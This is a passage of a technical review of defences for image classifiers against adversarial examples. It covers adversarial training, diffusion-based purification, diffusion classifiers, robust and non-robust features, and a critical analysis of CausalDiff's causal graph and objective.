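# Defending classifiers against adversarial examples by separating label-causal from label-non-causal features

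## Adversarial examples and defences that clean the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. In the standard case, the input is a photograph, and the altered copy looks the same to a person as the original, which the classifier labelled correctly. Broadly, defences either train the classifier on attacked images or leave it unchanged and clean each image first, usually with a generative model (a network that has learned what natural images look like). A newer group of defences cleans latent factors, the variables in a model's learned internal description of an image, and tries to separate the factors that determine the label from those that do not. These defences are motivated by a difficulty with cleaning pixels.

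### What the attacker may change

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition. A classifier g computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Take an image x that g correctly assigns to class c, a distance d between images, and a limit ε. A valid image z is adversarial for g at x if g assigns z to some class other than c and d(x, z) ≤ ε. Attackers look for such a z by solving an optimisation problem:

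maximise L(g(z), c) over z, subject to d(x, z) ≤ ε

Here L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets further from the right answer. The most common choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to class c.

Most papers use one of two distances, both measured on pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, and its usual limit is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two images as points in space, and its usual limit is 0.5. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Shifting every number by 8/255 stays within the l∞ limit but gives an l2 distance of about 1.74, well over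 0.5. Shifting a single number by half its range stays within the l2 limit but breaks the l∞ limit.

Neither measure reliably reflects how visible a change is. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting a picture by one pixel produces a large l2 distance but no visible difference. The paper's attack, StAdv, moves pixels instead of recolouring them. It gives every pixel a small displacement and fills in the new image by interpolating between the four nearest original pixels. It searches for displacements that fool the classifier, and keeps the warp smooth by penalising neighbouring pixels for moving in different directions. On two undefended CIFAR-10 networks, it succeeded on about 99% of images. The later comparisons of defences discussed here cap the StAdv distortion at 0.05.

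### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes that the attacker also knows the defence, except for the random numbers it will draw at test time. A black-box attacker can see only the classifier's outputs. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the particular defence. Only an adaptive attack properly tests a defence that cleans the input, because gradients computed through the classifier alone leave out the cleaning step and so are not the gradients of the defended system.

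The basic white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the standard tool. PGD computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves each value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the image back within the perturbation limit if it has exceeded it, and repeats.

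PGD fails when the gradients are useless, and a defence can have useless gradients without being robust. This is gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, found that seven relied on it, and broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. Two of their techniques recur throughout the later literature:

- Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the defence normally but replaces it with a simpler function when computing gradients. A purifier returns roughly the image it received, so the attacker can pretend that it does nothing at all.
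- Expectation over Transformation (EOT) deals with randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, and a third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), is a random search that tries square-shaped changes at random positions. It uses only the model's output scores, so it does not depend on the quality of the gradients. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy fell by over ten percentage points for 13 of them. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

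Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without any attack. Because robust accuracy depends on the attack used, it is an upper estimate that a better attack can lower unless a proof rules this out.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's task as a contest between two optimisations:

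minimise over θ the average of [ maximise over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The weights of the network are θ, the true label is y, and S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. In practice, the defender runs PGD on each batch of training images to find a damaging change δ, then updates the weights so that the network classifies the changed images correctly. A network with a low loss under this formula would resist every attack within S. But the defender must choose S before training, and the formula gives no protection against changes outside S.

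In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) collected figures that show how much this matters for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Each row gives the robust accuracies, in per cent, of a network trained against one attack.

| Trained against | l∞, limit 8/255 | l2, limit 1 | StAdv, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| l2 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| StAdv | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |

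This comparison uses an l2 limit of 1, twice the usual one, which makes the transfer from l∞ to l2 look worse than it often is. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested a stronger l∞-trained network that scored 70.90% on l∞ attacks and 69.73% on l2 attacks with a limit of 0.5, but only 2.93% on StAdv. Four l∞-trained networks in a comparison by Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, kept only 8 to 12% accuracy against attacks that limit the summed size of all changes (the l1 distance). How much accuracy these networks lose therefore depends on how different the new attack is from the one used in training.

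One can train against a broader notion of visual similarity. In the table's setting, this gave 30.2, 34.9 and 46.4% on the three attacks. These results are more even, but each is lower than that of the network trained for that attack. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) still describe generalisation to new attacks without retraining as largely unsolved in *NADD*.

### Cleaning pixels with a diffusion model

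Purification does not require choosing S at training time. A purifier cleans each image, whether or not it has been attacked, before an ordinary classifier labels it. Because the purifier is not trained on attacks, it is not tailored to any particular one. Early purifiers used several kinds of generative model, while most recent ones use diffusion models.

A diffusion model has a noising half and a denoising half. The noising half requires no learning. It blends an image x with Gaussian noise ε in proportions that depend on a time t:

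xₜ = √αₜ · x + σₜ · ε

At small t the picture is slightly grainy, and at the largest t it is almost pure noise. The denoising half is a neural network trained to predict the noise ε from xₜ and t by minimising the squared error. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise.

The denoising error also carries information about probability. Chen and colleagues use the standard inequality

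log p(x) ≥ −(average over t and ε of wₜ · ‖predicted noise − ε‖²) + C

where p(x) is the probability density that the model assigns to the image, wₜ is a weight for each noise level, and C is a small constant. If the network predicts the added noise well, the image must be one that the model finds probable. The converse does not follow, since a large error may only mean that the bound is loose at that image.

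Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier. The defender picks a noise level τ between 0 (no noise) and 1 (pure noise), typically around 0.1. DiffPure blends the incoming image with noise up to that level, then runs the diffusion model's denoising process from τ back to 0, adding a little fresh randomness along the way. The classifier then receives the result. The idea is that the noise swamps the adversarial change, which is a fine, fragile pattern, but leaves an object such as a dog recognisable enough for the denoiser to restore.

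Two theorems accompany the method. By the first, the distribution of noised clean images and the distribution of noised attacked images never move apart as the noise grows, and they keep converging until they coincide. The second bounds the distance between the purified image x̂ and the original clean image x, with high probability:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(exp(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

Here δ is the attacker's change, γ is a quantity that rises with τ, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on τ. The last two terms come from the noise. The first term does not shrink as τ grows, so the bound is tightest at τ = 0, where the purifier does nothing. The bound therefore accounts for the harm that noise does but not its benefit. Neither theorem gives a best value of τ, and as Nguyen and colleagues observe, convergence of the two distributions does not guarantee that a particular image is still in its own class after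 purification.

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier on CIFAR-10 under the l∞ limit. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) reduced this to 46.84% with a stronger attack.

Likelihood maximisation, from Chen and colleagues, uses the same kind of model differently. It never replaces the image with a noised copy. Instead it edits the image directly so that the denoising error falls, which by the inequality above pushes up a lower bound on its probability:

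1. Start with the incoming image as the working copy.
2. Draw one random noise level and one random noise pattern, noise the working copy, and measure how badly the network predicts the noise.
3. Compute how that error responds to each pixel value, and move the working copy in the direction that reduces it, with some momentum from earlier steps.
4. Clip the working copy so that no value differs from the incoming image by more than a budget η.
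5. Repeat from step 2, five times in all.

This defence is close to PGD. It uses the same gradient steps and clipping, but increases the image's probability instead of the classifier's loss. Because the defender does not know the true label, the method increases the image's overall probability, without conditioning on a class. The defender hopes that the nearest probable image belongs to the right class.

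### How much cleaning is enough

For both purifiers, it is hard to choose how much noise to add. Too little leaves the attack in place, while too much removes the features that identify a dog, for example, and the denoiser then generates a plausible picture of something else. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the effect of too much noise with data that cluster around two values, 1 and −1. After heavy noising, a point that starts near 1 can be denoised to −1, which is a probable value but belongs to the wrong cluster.

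Nie and colleagues measured the trade-off by varying τ on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell steadily as noise increased. Robust accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at τ = 0.15 for StAdv and at 0.075 or 0.1 for the l∞ and l2 attacks. (The paper's text and tables differ on which value goes with which norm.) For the comparison across all three attacks, they used 0.125. Lee and Kim found the same rise and fall with their stronger l∞ attack, but the peak came at 200 of 1,000 noising steps, equivalent to τ = 0.2. They used only five denoising steps, so the two peaks are not strictly comparable. Still, the best setting seems to depend on how capable the attacker is as well as on the kind of change made to the image.

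The right amount of noise also differs between images. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, show a dog image that the classifier labels "frog" after DiffPure with 100 noising steps, but "dog" after 60. For another image, 100 steps are too few to remove the attack. They therefore estimate how far each image lies from clean data and set its noise accordingly. The estimate comes from the gradient of the log-probability, which is larger for images to which the model assigns low probability. They show that this gradient grows with the size of an l∞ change, up to 8/255, but this does not establish that it measures smooth warps equally well.

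Other remedies vary the noise within an image or correct for it afterwards. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) observes that the two demands on the noise level contradict each other, so it puts heavy noise on the regions that the classifier attends to most and light noise elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues use much more noise than DiffPure does, then steer the output to a distance from the input image that is large enough to escape the attack and small enough to keep the content.

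Likelihood maximisation adds no lasting noise, but its budget η behaves the same way. Chen and colleagues found that robust accuracy first rose and then fell as η grew, because a small budget could not move the image out of the region where the classifier errs, while a large one could move it into another class. The difficulty therefore comes from changing pixels by some overall amount when the evidence for the label and the attacker's pattern occupy the same pixels, and is not specific to Gaussian noise.

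Diffusion purifiers have drawbacks even when there is no attack. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, Chen and Lu (2025) found that they visibly alter textures in clean photographs and perform poorly when colours shift, because they make unfamiliar images more like their training data. Nie and colleagues had already listed sensitivity to colour among DiffPure's limitations.

A defender who knew which attack was coming could tune the defence's setting for it. Against an unseen attack, meaning a type not used in building the defence, the defender has to guess the setting. Latent defences such as *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and Guo, 2024) aim to avoid this guess by classifying only from the factors that determine the label.

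### Classifying by probability

Chen and colleagues also observed that, in the attacks that beat DiffPure, traces of the attacker's pattern survived the cleaning and misled the ordinary classifier behind the purifier. The attacks did not make the diffusion model produce an image of another class, which suggests replacing the classifier as well.

An ordinary classifier learns the boundary between classes directly. A generative classifier instead asks, for each label, how probable the image would be if that label were true, and picks the label with the highest answer. Bayes' theorem links the two views:

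p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y)

When all classes are equally common, only p(x | y) affects the choice of label. The diffusion classifier of Chen and colleagues estimates p(x | y) with a diffusion model that accepts a label as an extra input. It adds noise to the image, has the network predict that noise once for each class, averages the errors over noise levels, and chooses the label with the smallest average error. This relies on the inequality being nearly tight for every class. A plain implementation needs a separate pass for each class at each noise level, so Chen and colleagues changed the network's last layer to predict the noise for all classes at once.

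A diffusion classifier with a theoretically optimal denoiser reached 100% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at both norm limits. That denoiser is optimal on the training and test images together, so the classifier in effect compares each attacked image with stored examples that include its own original. With a trained denoiser, robust accuracy was 35.94% on l∞ and 76.95% on l2. Three earlier generative classifiers in the same comparison scored between 0 and 8.20% on l∞, so classifying by probability does not in itself protect against attacks.

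Adding likelihood maximisation in front of the diffusion classifier raised the scores to 75.67% on l∞ and 82.03% on l2, and the combined system scored 89.45% on StAdv. Without the cleaning step, the diffusion classifier scored 93.55% both under StAdv and with no attack, so the attack caused no additional errors on the 512 test images. This could mean that the classifier is robust to StAdv or that the attack was not working. Chen and colleagues argue that their gradients are not masked because they vary little between random draws. They tested the combined system mainly with BPDA, since computing the exact gradient through five cleaning steps needed too much memory. With a single cleaning step they could run both, and robust accuracy was 69.53% with the exact gradient and 69.92% with BPDA. The close match supports using BPDA at one step, but its adequacy at five is an extrapolation.

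## What makes a feature label-causal

The diffusion classifier scores a whole image, so a horse's coat and the field behind the horse affect the result along with the horse itself. Zhang and colleagues built CausalDiff to ignore such features. They start from the idea that people look for the features that determine what an object is and disregard the rest. They express this idea as a structural causal model, a graph with equations that describe which variables produce which others.

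### The assumed graph

The model has four variables. X is the image and Y is its label. The label-causal factor S stands for the latent features that determine the label, and the label-non-causal factor Z stands for everything else that goes into the image. For a picture of a horse, Zhang and colleagues place the characteristics of the eyes, ears, nose and mouth in S, and the coat colour and background in Z. Arrows run from S to Y, from S to X and from Z to X, and there are no others. The probability of any combination of values is then a product with one term per variable:

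p(x, y, s, z) = p(y | s) · p(x | s, z) · p(z) · p(s)

In other words, the world draws s and z independently, makes the picture from both, and makes the label from s alone.

To see how the label depends on the other three variables, divide this product by p(x, s, z), which is the same product without its first term:

p(y | x, s, z) = p(y | s) p(x | s, z) p(z) p(s) / [p(x | s, z) p(z) p(s)] = p(y | s)

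Once S is known, neither Z nor the image X gives any more information about the label Y. Mutual information, I(A;B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, so this condition is written I(Y; X, Z | S) = 0. A classifier that knew S could therefore ignore the image, including anything an attacker had added to it.

But a classifier has to infer S from the image, and given the image, S and Z are no longer independent. Suppose s and z are coin flips, each 0 or 1, the label is y = s, and the "image" is the sum x = s + z. Knowing z alone does not help predict y. But if x = 1, exactly one of s and z is 1, so learning z reveals y. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about a similar graph. An attack exploits the classifier's need to infer S from the image. By changing X, it can shift the classifier's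 estimate of S even though the real horse is unchanged. The graph does not guarantee that this estimate is stable.

The graph also implies that p(y, z) = p(y) · p(z), so the background alone carries no information about the label. Real photographs violate this independence, since most pictures of ships also show water. If a model reproduces such photographs while keeping Z independent of S, then S must account for the link between ships and water, because it is the only factor connected to both the label and the image. S would then contain some of the ship's usual surroundings as well as the ship.

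Liu and colleagues avoid this by letting their two factors correlate, and they call the independence assumed in some earlier models unrealistic. In their example, desks tend to appear in workspaces and beds in bedrooms. A desk moved into a bedroom is still a desk, so the room does not cause the label, even though the two are correlated in the data. They switch to independent factors only when predicting in a new setting where the old correlation may not hold. CausalDiff assumes independence from the start, although Zhang and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues for the claim that the factors can be identified from data. A later section discusses that claim.

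### Robust and non-robust features

It is tempting to equate label-causal features with robust ones. The usual definitions of robustness come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For them, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

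- f is ρ-useful if the average of y · f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ > 0. The feature correlates with the label.
- f is γ-robustly useful if the average of [the minimum of y · f(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ] is at least γ, for some γ > 0. It still correlates with the label after the attacker has done the worst possible damage.
- f is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second condition for every γ ≥ 0.

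These definitions of robust and non-robust features rely on correlations and a set of allowed changes, not on causes. A feature may be robust to small brightness changes and non-robust to small warps, but whether it determines the label does not depend on which changes the attacker is allowed to make.

Ilyas and colleagues then showed that non-robust features carry real information about the label:

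1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training image, say of a dog, pick another class, say cat, and alter the image slightly until the classifier outputs "cat".
3. Store the altered image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat". Do this across the training set.
4. Train a new classifier on the stored images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

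This training set looks mislabelled to a person, but when target classes were picked at random, the new classifier scored 63.3% on the real test images. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%. In a harder version, each class had one fixed target, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the classifier still scored 43.7%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%. Only the attacker's small changes systematically linked the images to the correct use of "cat", so these changes must contain patterns that also accompany cats in ordinary photographs.

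Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) extended the result to medicine in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. They ran the random-target version on five imaging tasks, and the classifiers beat chance on all of them. Tissue slides gave 59.24% against a chance level of 11%, and chest X-rays for pneumonia gave 81.62% against 50%. Some of the patterns the classifiers learned could be faint signs of disease and others could be traces of the equipment. The experiment cannot distinguish the two because it tests only whether a pattern predicts the label.

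Some attacks do not use such features. Crawford and colleagues built altered images that fool one network while leaving the outputs of other networks of the same design almost unchanged. Training on these images gave about chance accuracy, 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones. They call these cases adversarial bugs, meaning flaws specific to one network's weights. To estimate how common bugs are, they measured how much an attack on one network changed the average output of four others, as a fraction of the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an l∞ limit of 3/255, that fraction was below a tenth for 39.6% of successful attacks. At the usual limit of 8/255, this was true of only 0.2% of successful attacks against an ordinary network, but 36.6% against an adversarially trained one. Bugs therefore matter more once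 a network has some protection. They also fall outside the division into S and Z because they are flaws in a network, not properties of the image, and a network that estimates S could have them too.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful beyond ordinary labelled training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt to hold only robust or only non-robust features, using labelled training and three methods that need no labels, one of them a diffusion model. Across the four methods, robust features gave at least 79.1% of the accuracy that the same method achieved on the original images, while non-robust features gave as little as 30.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features work more like shortcuts for labelled training than like general properties of the images. This gives some reason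 to hope that a factor learned partly by generating images will contain fewer non-robust features.

Features described as "robust" are not reliably robust. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt a training set from the features of an adversarially trained network and found that ordinary training on it gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, their network scored 42.2% at a limit of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained original scored 61.6%. They found that non-robust features had returned, and argue that a feature depends on how a network processes the image as well as on the data. If so, one network's response to the shape of a horse's ears could be stable and another's fragile, although the shape would be label-causal for both.

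### Stable predictors and content

Research on changing data distributions distinguishes invariant attributes from spurious ones. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, call an attribute invariant if it determines the label consistently across data distributions, and spurious if it goes with the label only in some groups. The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of land birds appear over land and 95% of water birds over water. In the test set, half of the birds are over the wrong background, so a classifier that has learned the backgrounds fails on that half.

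A label-causal feature should remain predictive in this kind of test, but a non-causal feature can too. If every available dataset showed ships at sea, water would predict "ship" in all of them, even though water doesn't make an object a ship. Even when a cause is stable, the best way to infer it from an image can change. Liu and colleagues show a handwritten figure that could be a 3 or a 5. The best guess depends on how often people write each digit in a given setting, so it can change between settings even if people form their digits the same way.

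Whether a feature is label-causal depends on the question that the labels answer, so S and Z do not correspond to the everyday categories of content (what a picture shows) and style (how it looks). The field behind a horse is content, but it belongs in Z. Colour usually counts as style, but it belongs in S when the labels distinguish red traffic lights from green ones. If a dataset sorted horses by coat colour, the colour would move into S and the ears into Z.

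### Fragile causes and sturdy non-causes

A feature can determine the label and still be easy to erase. For example, a faint mark in a small image of a traffic sign might distinguish it from another sign. If the mark covers 30 pixels and differs from its surroundings by 0.03 in each of the three colour values, erasing it is an l∞ change of 0.03 and an l2 change of about 0.28. Both are within the usual limits (8/255, or about 0.031, for l∞ and 0.5 for l2). The real sign's label hasn't changed, but the image no longer shows the mark, so a classifier that reads only label-causal features can't tell the two signs apart.

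Less extreme cases may be common. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, some of what an attacker changes belongs in S.

A large background is the opposite case, since it does not determine the label but turning a meadow into a lake requires changing many pixels. A classifier under attack may therefore do better by relying on the background. This possibility conflicts with *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Causality* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2022), which concludes that adversarial vulnerability originates in a focus on spurious correlations. If that were the whole explanation, adversarial training should reduce reliance on spurious features.

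Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that it can do the reverse. They first analysed a linear regression in which only some "core" features determine the outcome, while other, spurious features correlate with them. Under an attack with lp limit ε, the expected loss is

(1 − 2/π) · σ² + (√(2/π) · σ + ε · ‖θ‖q)²

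where σ is the typical size of the error without an attack, θ is the list of weights on the features, and q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker's contribution therefore depends on the size of the weights, and the way to measure that size depends on the attack. For an l2 attack, q = 2. Splitting a weight of 1 equally between a core feature and a spurious one reduces the l2 size from 1 to about 0.71, so training favours using both. For an l∞ attack, q = 1, and the same split leaves the size at 1. Spurious features then help only if their values are larger than those of the core features, because smaller weights are enough to use them.

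Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained networks, ten trained against l2 attacks and ten against l∞ attacks, on several image datasets. One dataset replaces each object's background with one from the same class or from a random class. Nine of the ten l2-trained networks lost more accuracy from random-class backgrounds than ordinary networks did, compared with five of the ten l∞-trained networks. On Waterbirds, the accuracy gap between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds grew for all ten l2-trained networks and six of the l∞-trained ones. The effect is clear for l2 training, but the l∞ results are close to what chance would give.

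The effect of adversarial training also depends on how the data shifts. In tests by Moayeri and colleagues, adversarially trained networks lost accuracy on blurred or noisy images only in proportion to their lower accuracy on normal images, but they lost more than that on photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions. Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted medical images in four of their five tasks, raising it from 24.89% to 45.78% on tissue slides. These findings are compatible because blur and noise preserve the correlation between an object and its surroundings, while an unusual location breaks it.

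In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that correlated with the class. The stronger the correlation, the more accurate the trained network was under attack, as long as the test images were tinted too. High robust accuracy therefore does not show that a classifier relies on label-causal features.

Later work has narrowed the claim about adversarial training. Wang and colleagues analysed linear classifiers with one invariant and one spurious feature. When the spurious feature separated the classes more easily and was strongly correlated with the label, training with either l2 or l∞ attacks increased reliance on it. When the correlation was moderate, or the invariant feature separated the classes more easily, l∞ attacks could reduce that reliance. Their experiments used only synthetic data, because separability is hard to measure in real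 images. Reliance on spurious features may also depend more on the training data than on the training method, according to an ImageNet study cited in *Corner Cases* (2025).

### Which way the arrows run

An obvious objection to the graph is that it has the arrow between S and Y backwards. An animal has a horse's ears because it is a horse. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, hold that most machine-learning tasks are anti-causal, meaning that the labels cause the observations and the classifier has to infer the cause from the effect. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes handwritten digits this way, since the writer first decides which digit to write and that decision produces the image.

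Two kinds of evidence support this view, though neither is conclusive. First, unlabelled images often improve image classifiers. If images caused labels, the distribution of images should carry no information about how labels depend on them. If labels cause images, the classes can form clusters in that distribution. But clusters can also appear if S causes both the image and the label, as CausalDiff assumes. Second, *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016) trained an algorithm to infer causal direction from data and applied it to collections of photographs. Features of the objects themselves were consistently related to features that the algorithm classed as effects of the object's presence. This supports an arrow from category to appearance, but it relies on an algorithm's inferences from observational data.

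Defenders of the graph can reply that Y is the label a person gives, not the animal's species. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) makes this distinction for language data. When people annotate existing texts, the text causes the label, because changing the text could change the annotation but not vice versa. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives an example in which the direction depends on who supplies the label. If authors state their intention before writing, the intention causes the text, but if other people read the text and label its intention, the text causes the label. On this reading, CausalDiff's graph describes how a person labels a picture, which fits Zhang and colleagues' motivation for it.

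Liu and colleagues defend a similar graph with the example of a photographer who takes a picture of a scene and labels it. Distracting the photographer may spoil the label but does not change the picture, so the label does not cause the picture. The picture does not cause the label either, because breaking the camera's sensor spoils the picture without changing the label. Changing the shape of the object changes both, so both depend on something in the scene.

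This works if the labels come from a photographer who can see the scene. But many datasets, including CIFAR-10, were labeled by people who saw only the picture, and a broken sensor could well change their labels. The arrows would then run from the image to what the annotator perceives, and from there to the label. Changing the image could therefore change S, which is impossible in CausalDiff's graph. The label stays the same under attack only because human perception happens to be insensitive to such small changes, and a network that estimates S may not be.

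However, reversing the arrow between S and Y does not change the defence's calculations. By Bayes' theorem, p(s) · p(y | s) = p(y) · p(s | y), so a graph in which the category produces S, and S and Z produce the image, gives the same joint distribution and the same independences. Training on labelled photographs therefore cannot distinguish the two graphs, and the best classifier is the same under both. The graphs differ in what we would expect when something changes. For example, if horses became more common, we would expect p(y | s) to stay fixed under the original graph, and p(s | y) to stay fixed under the reversed one.

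Calling a feature "label-causal" is therefore a modelling assumption. Zhang and colleagues fitted their graph to photographs that already had labels, without intervening on anything outside the model. To test the assumption directly, researchers could edit one factor at a time, for instance by recolouring a horse's coat or reshaping its ears, and ask people to label the results. If the graph is right and the network has learned the intended factors, large enough edits to what the network encodes as S should change people's labels, and edits to what it encodes as Z should not.

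## How CausalDiff learns the two kinds of factor and classifies from one

CausalDiff, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, trains on ordinary images and their labels. The training data include no attacked images and don't mark which features belong in S and which in Z. The network's design and the loss it minimises determine how the features are divided. At test time, the system cleans the image slightly, looks for values of s and z that would explain it, and classifies it from s.

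### The network

CausalDiff consists of an encoder, a denoising network and a classifier. The encoder turns an image x into two vectors, s and z. The denoising network is a diffusion model that predicts the noise in a noised copy of the image, using s and z as a summary of the original. The classifier receives only s and outputs a probability for each label. So s and z together must hold enough information to reconstruct the image, and s must hold enough to predict the label without z.

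The denoising network processes an image in layers. Each layer produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record how strongly some pattern is present at each position. In an ordinary diffusion model, each layer takes account of the noise level t by multiplying its feature maps by one number and adding another. CausalDiff does this a second time, with numbers that depend on z and s:

output = z′ · (t₁ · GroupNorm(h) + t₂) + s′

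Here h stands for the layer's feature maps, and GroupNorm brings them to a common average and spread. The numbers t₁ and t₂ depend on the noise level. The terms z′ and s′ are linear functions of z and s respectively, so z scales the feature maps and s shifts them.

The scaling comes from *Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021), which trained an encoder to compress an image into a code of 512 numbers and a diffusion model to rebuild the image from that code. Its formula is the one above without s′. Zhang and colleagues added the shift. They assigned the roles this way because, they argue, a shift can change a feature vector's direction and so its meaning, whereas scaling acts more like a style control.

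The earlier model gives reason to doubt this. Its only learned code worked by scaling, yet on photographs of faces that code held much more than style. When Preechakul and colleagues changed the code, they got completely different people, with different facial shapes, lighting and overall structure. When they kept the code and changed only the random noise from which the diffusion model starts, they got small differences in hair, skin, eyes or mouth. Scaling can also change a vector's direction if each feature map has its own scaling factor, as in their model. For example, scaling (1, 1) by 2 and 0 gives (2, 0). The network's design therefore does not keep label information out of z, so the loss has to.

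### Deriving the objective

Zhang and colleagues want the two factors to carry as much information as possible about the image and its label, so they start from I(X,Y;S,Z). By the definition of mutual information,

I(X,Y;S,Z) = average of log [ p(x,y,s,z) / (p(x,y) · p(s,z)) ]

They then replace the numerator with the product that follows from their causal graph, p(s) · p(z) · p(x|s,z) · p(y|s), and leave the denominator alone. The logarithm splits into two parts:

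average of log [ p(x|s,z) · p(y|s) / p(x,y) ] + average of log [ p(s) · p(z) / p(s,z) ]

The second part is −I(S;Z). Multiplying and dividing by p(x) · p(y) inside the first part splits it again, into I(X;S,Z) + I(Y;S) − I(X;Y). The result is

I(X,Y;S,Z) = I(Y;S) + I(X;S,Z) − I(X;Y) − I(S;Z)

To maximise the right-hand side, training should make s and z together describe the image well but share no information, and it should make s predict the label. Training can ignore I(X;Y), which depends only on the data.

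### A term that is zero if the graph is right

S and Z are independent in the assumed graph, so p(s,z) = p(s) · p(z) and I(S;Z) = 0. The I(S;Z) term remains in the formula only because the derivation uses independence in the numerator but not in the denominator.

In the earlier coin-flip example, the label is y = s and the "image" is x = s + z. If the coins are independent, the image and label together determine both, so I(X,Y;S,Z) is 2 bits, and the formula also gives 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 2. If z always equals s, the two coins carry only one bit of information between them, so the true value is 1 bit, but the formula gives 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, which is too low by exactly I(S;Z).

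This happens whenever the factors are dependent. If we keep the rest of the graph but let S and Z correlate, as Liu and colleagues do with desks and workspaces, p(s,z) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving no −I(S;Z) term. So the term is zero if S and Z are independent, as assumed, and does not belong in the formula if they are dependent. It is best understood as a penalty that pushes the learned factors towards the assumed graph.

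The derivation also differs from training in where the factors come from. In the graph, s and z produce the image, but in training the encoder computes them from the image, so they cannot hold any information about the label that the image lacks. I(X,Y;S,Z) then equals I(X;S,Z), which does not include the label. The derivation therefore motivates the terms of the loss, but it does not prove that a network trained on them maximises the original quantity.

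The penalty still does something useful. If the label depends on the factors only through S, then Z cannot hold more information about the label than it holds about S:

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(S;Z)

Pushing I(S;Z) towards zero therefore removes label information from Z.

But the objective does not remove irrelevant information from S. For any pair of learned factors, if everything in Z is copied into S and Z is filled with random noise, the pair still holds the same information about the image, so I(X;S,Z) is unchanged. I(Y;S) cannot fall, because S has only gained information, and I(S;Z) drops to zero. The new pair therefore scores at least as highly as the original, even though S now includes the horse's coat colour and the field behind it. Something outside the objective would have to discourage this outcome, such as a limit on the size of s, the difficulty of rebuilding an image through shifts alone,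 or where training starts.

### The bottleneck

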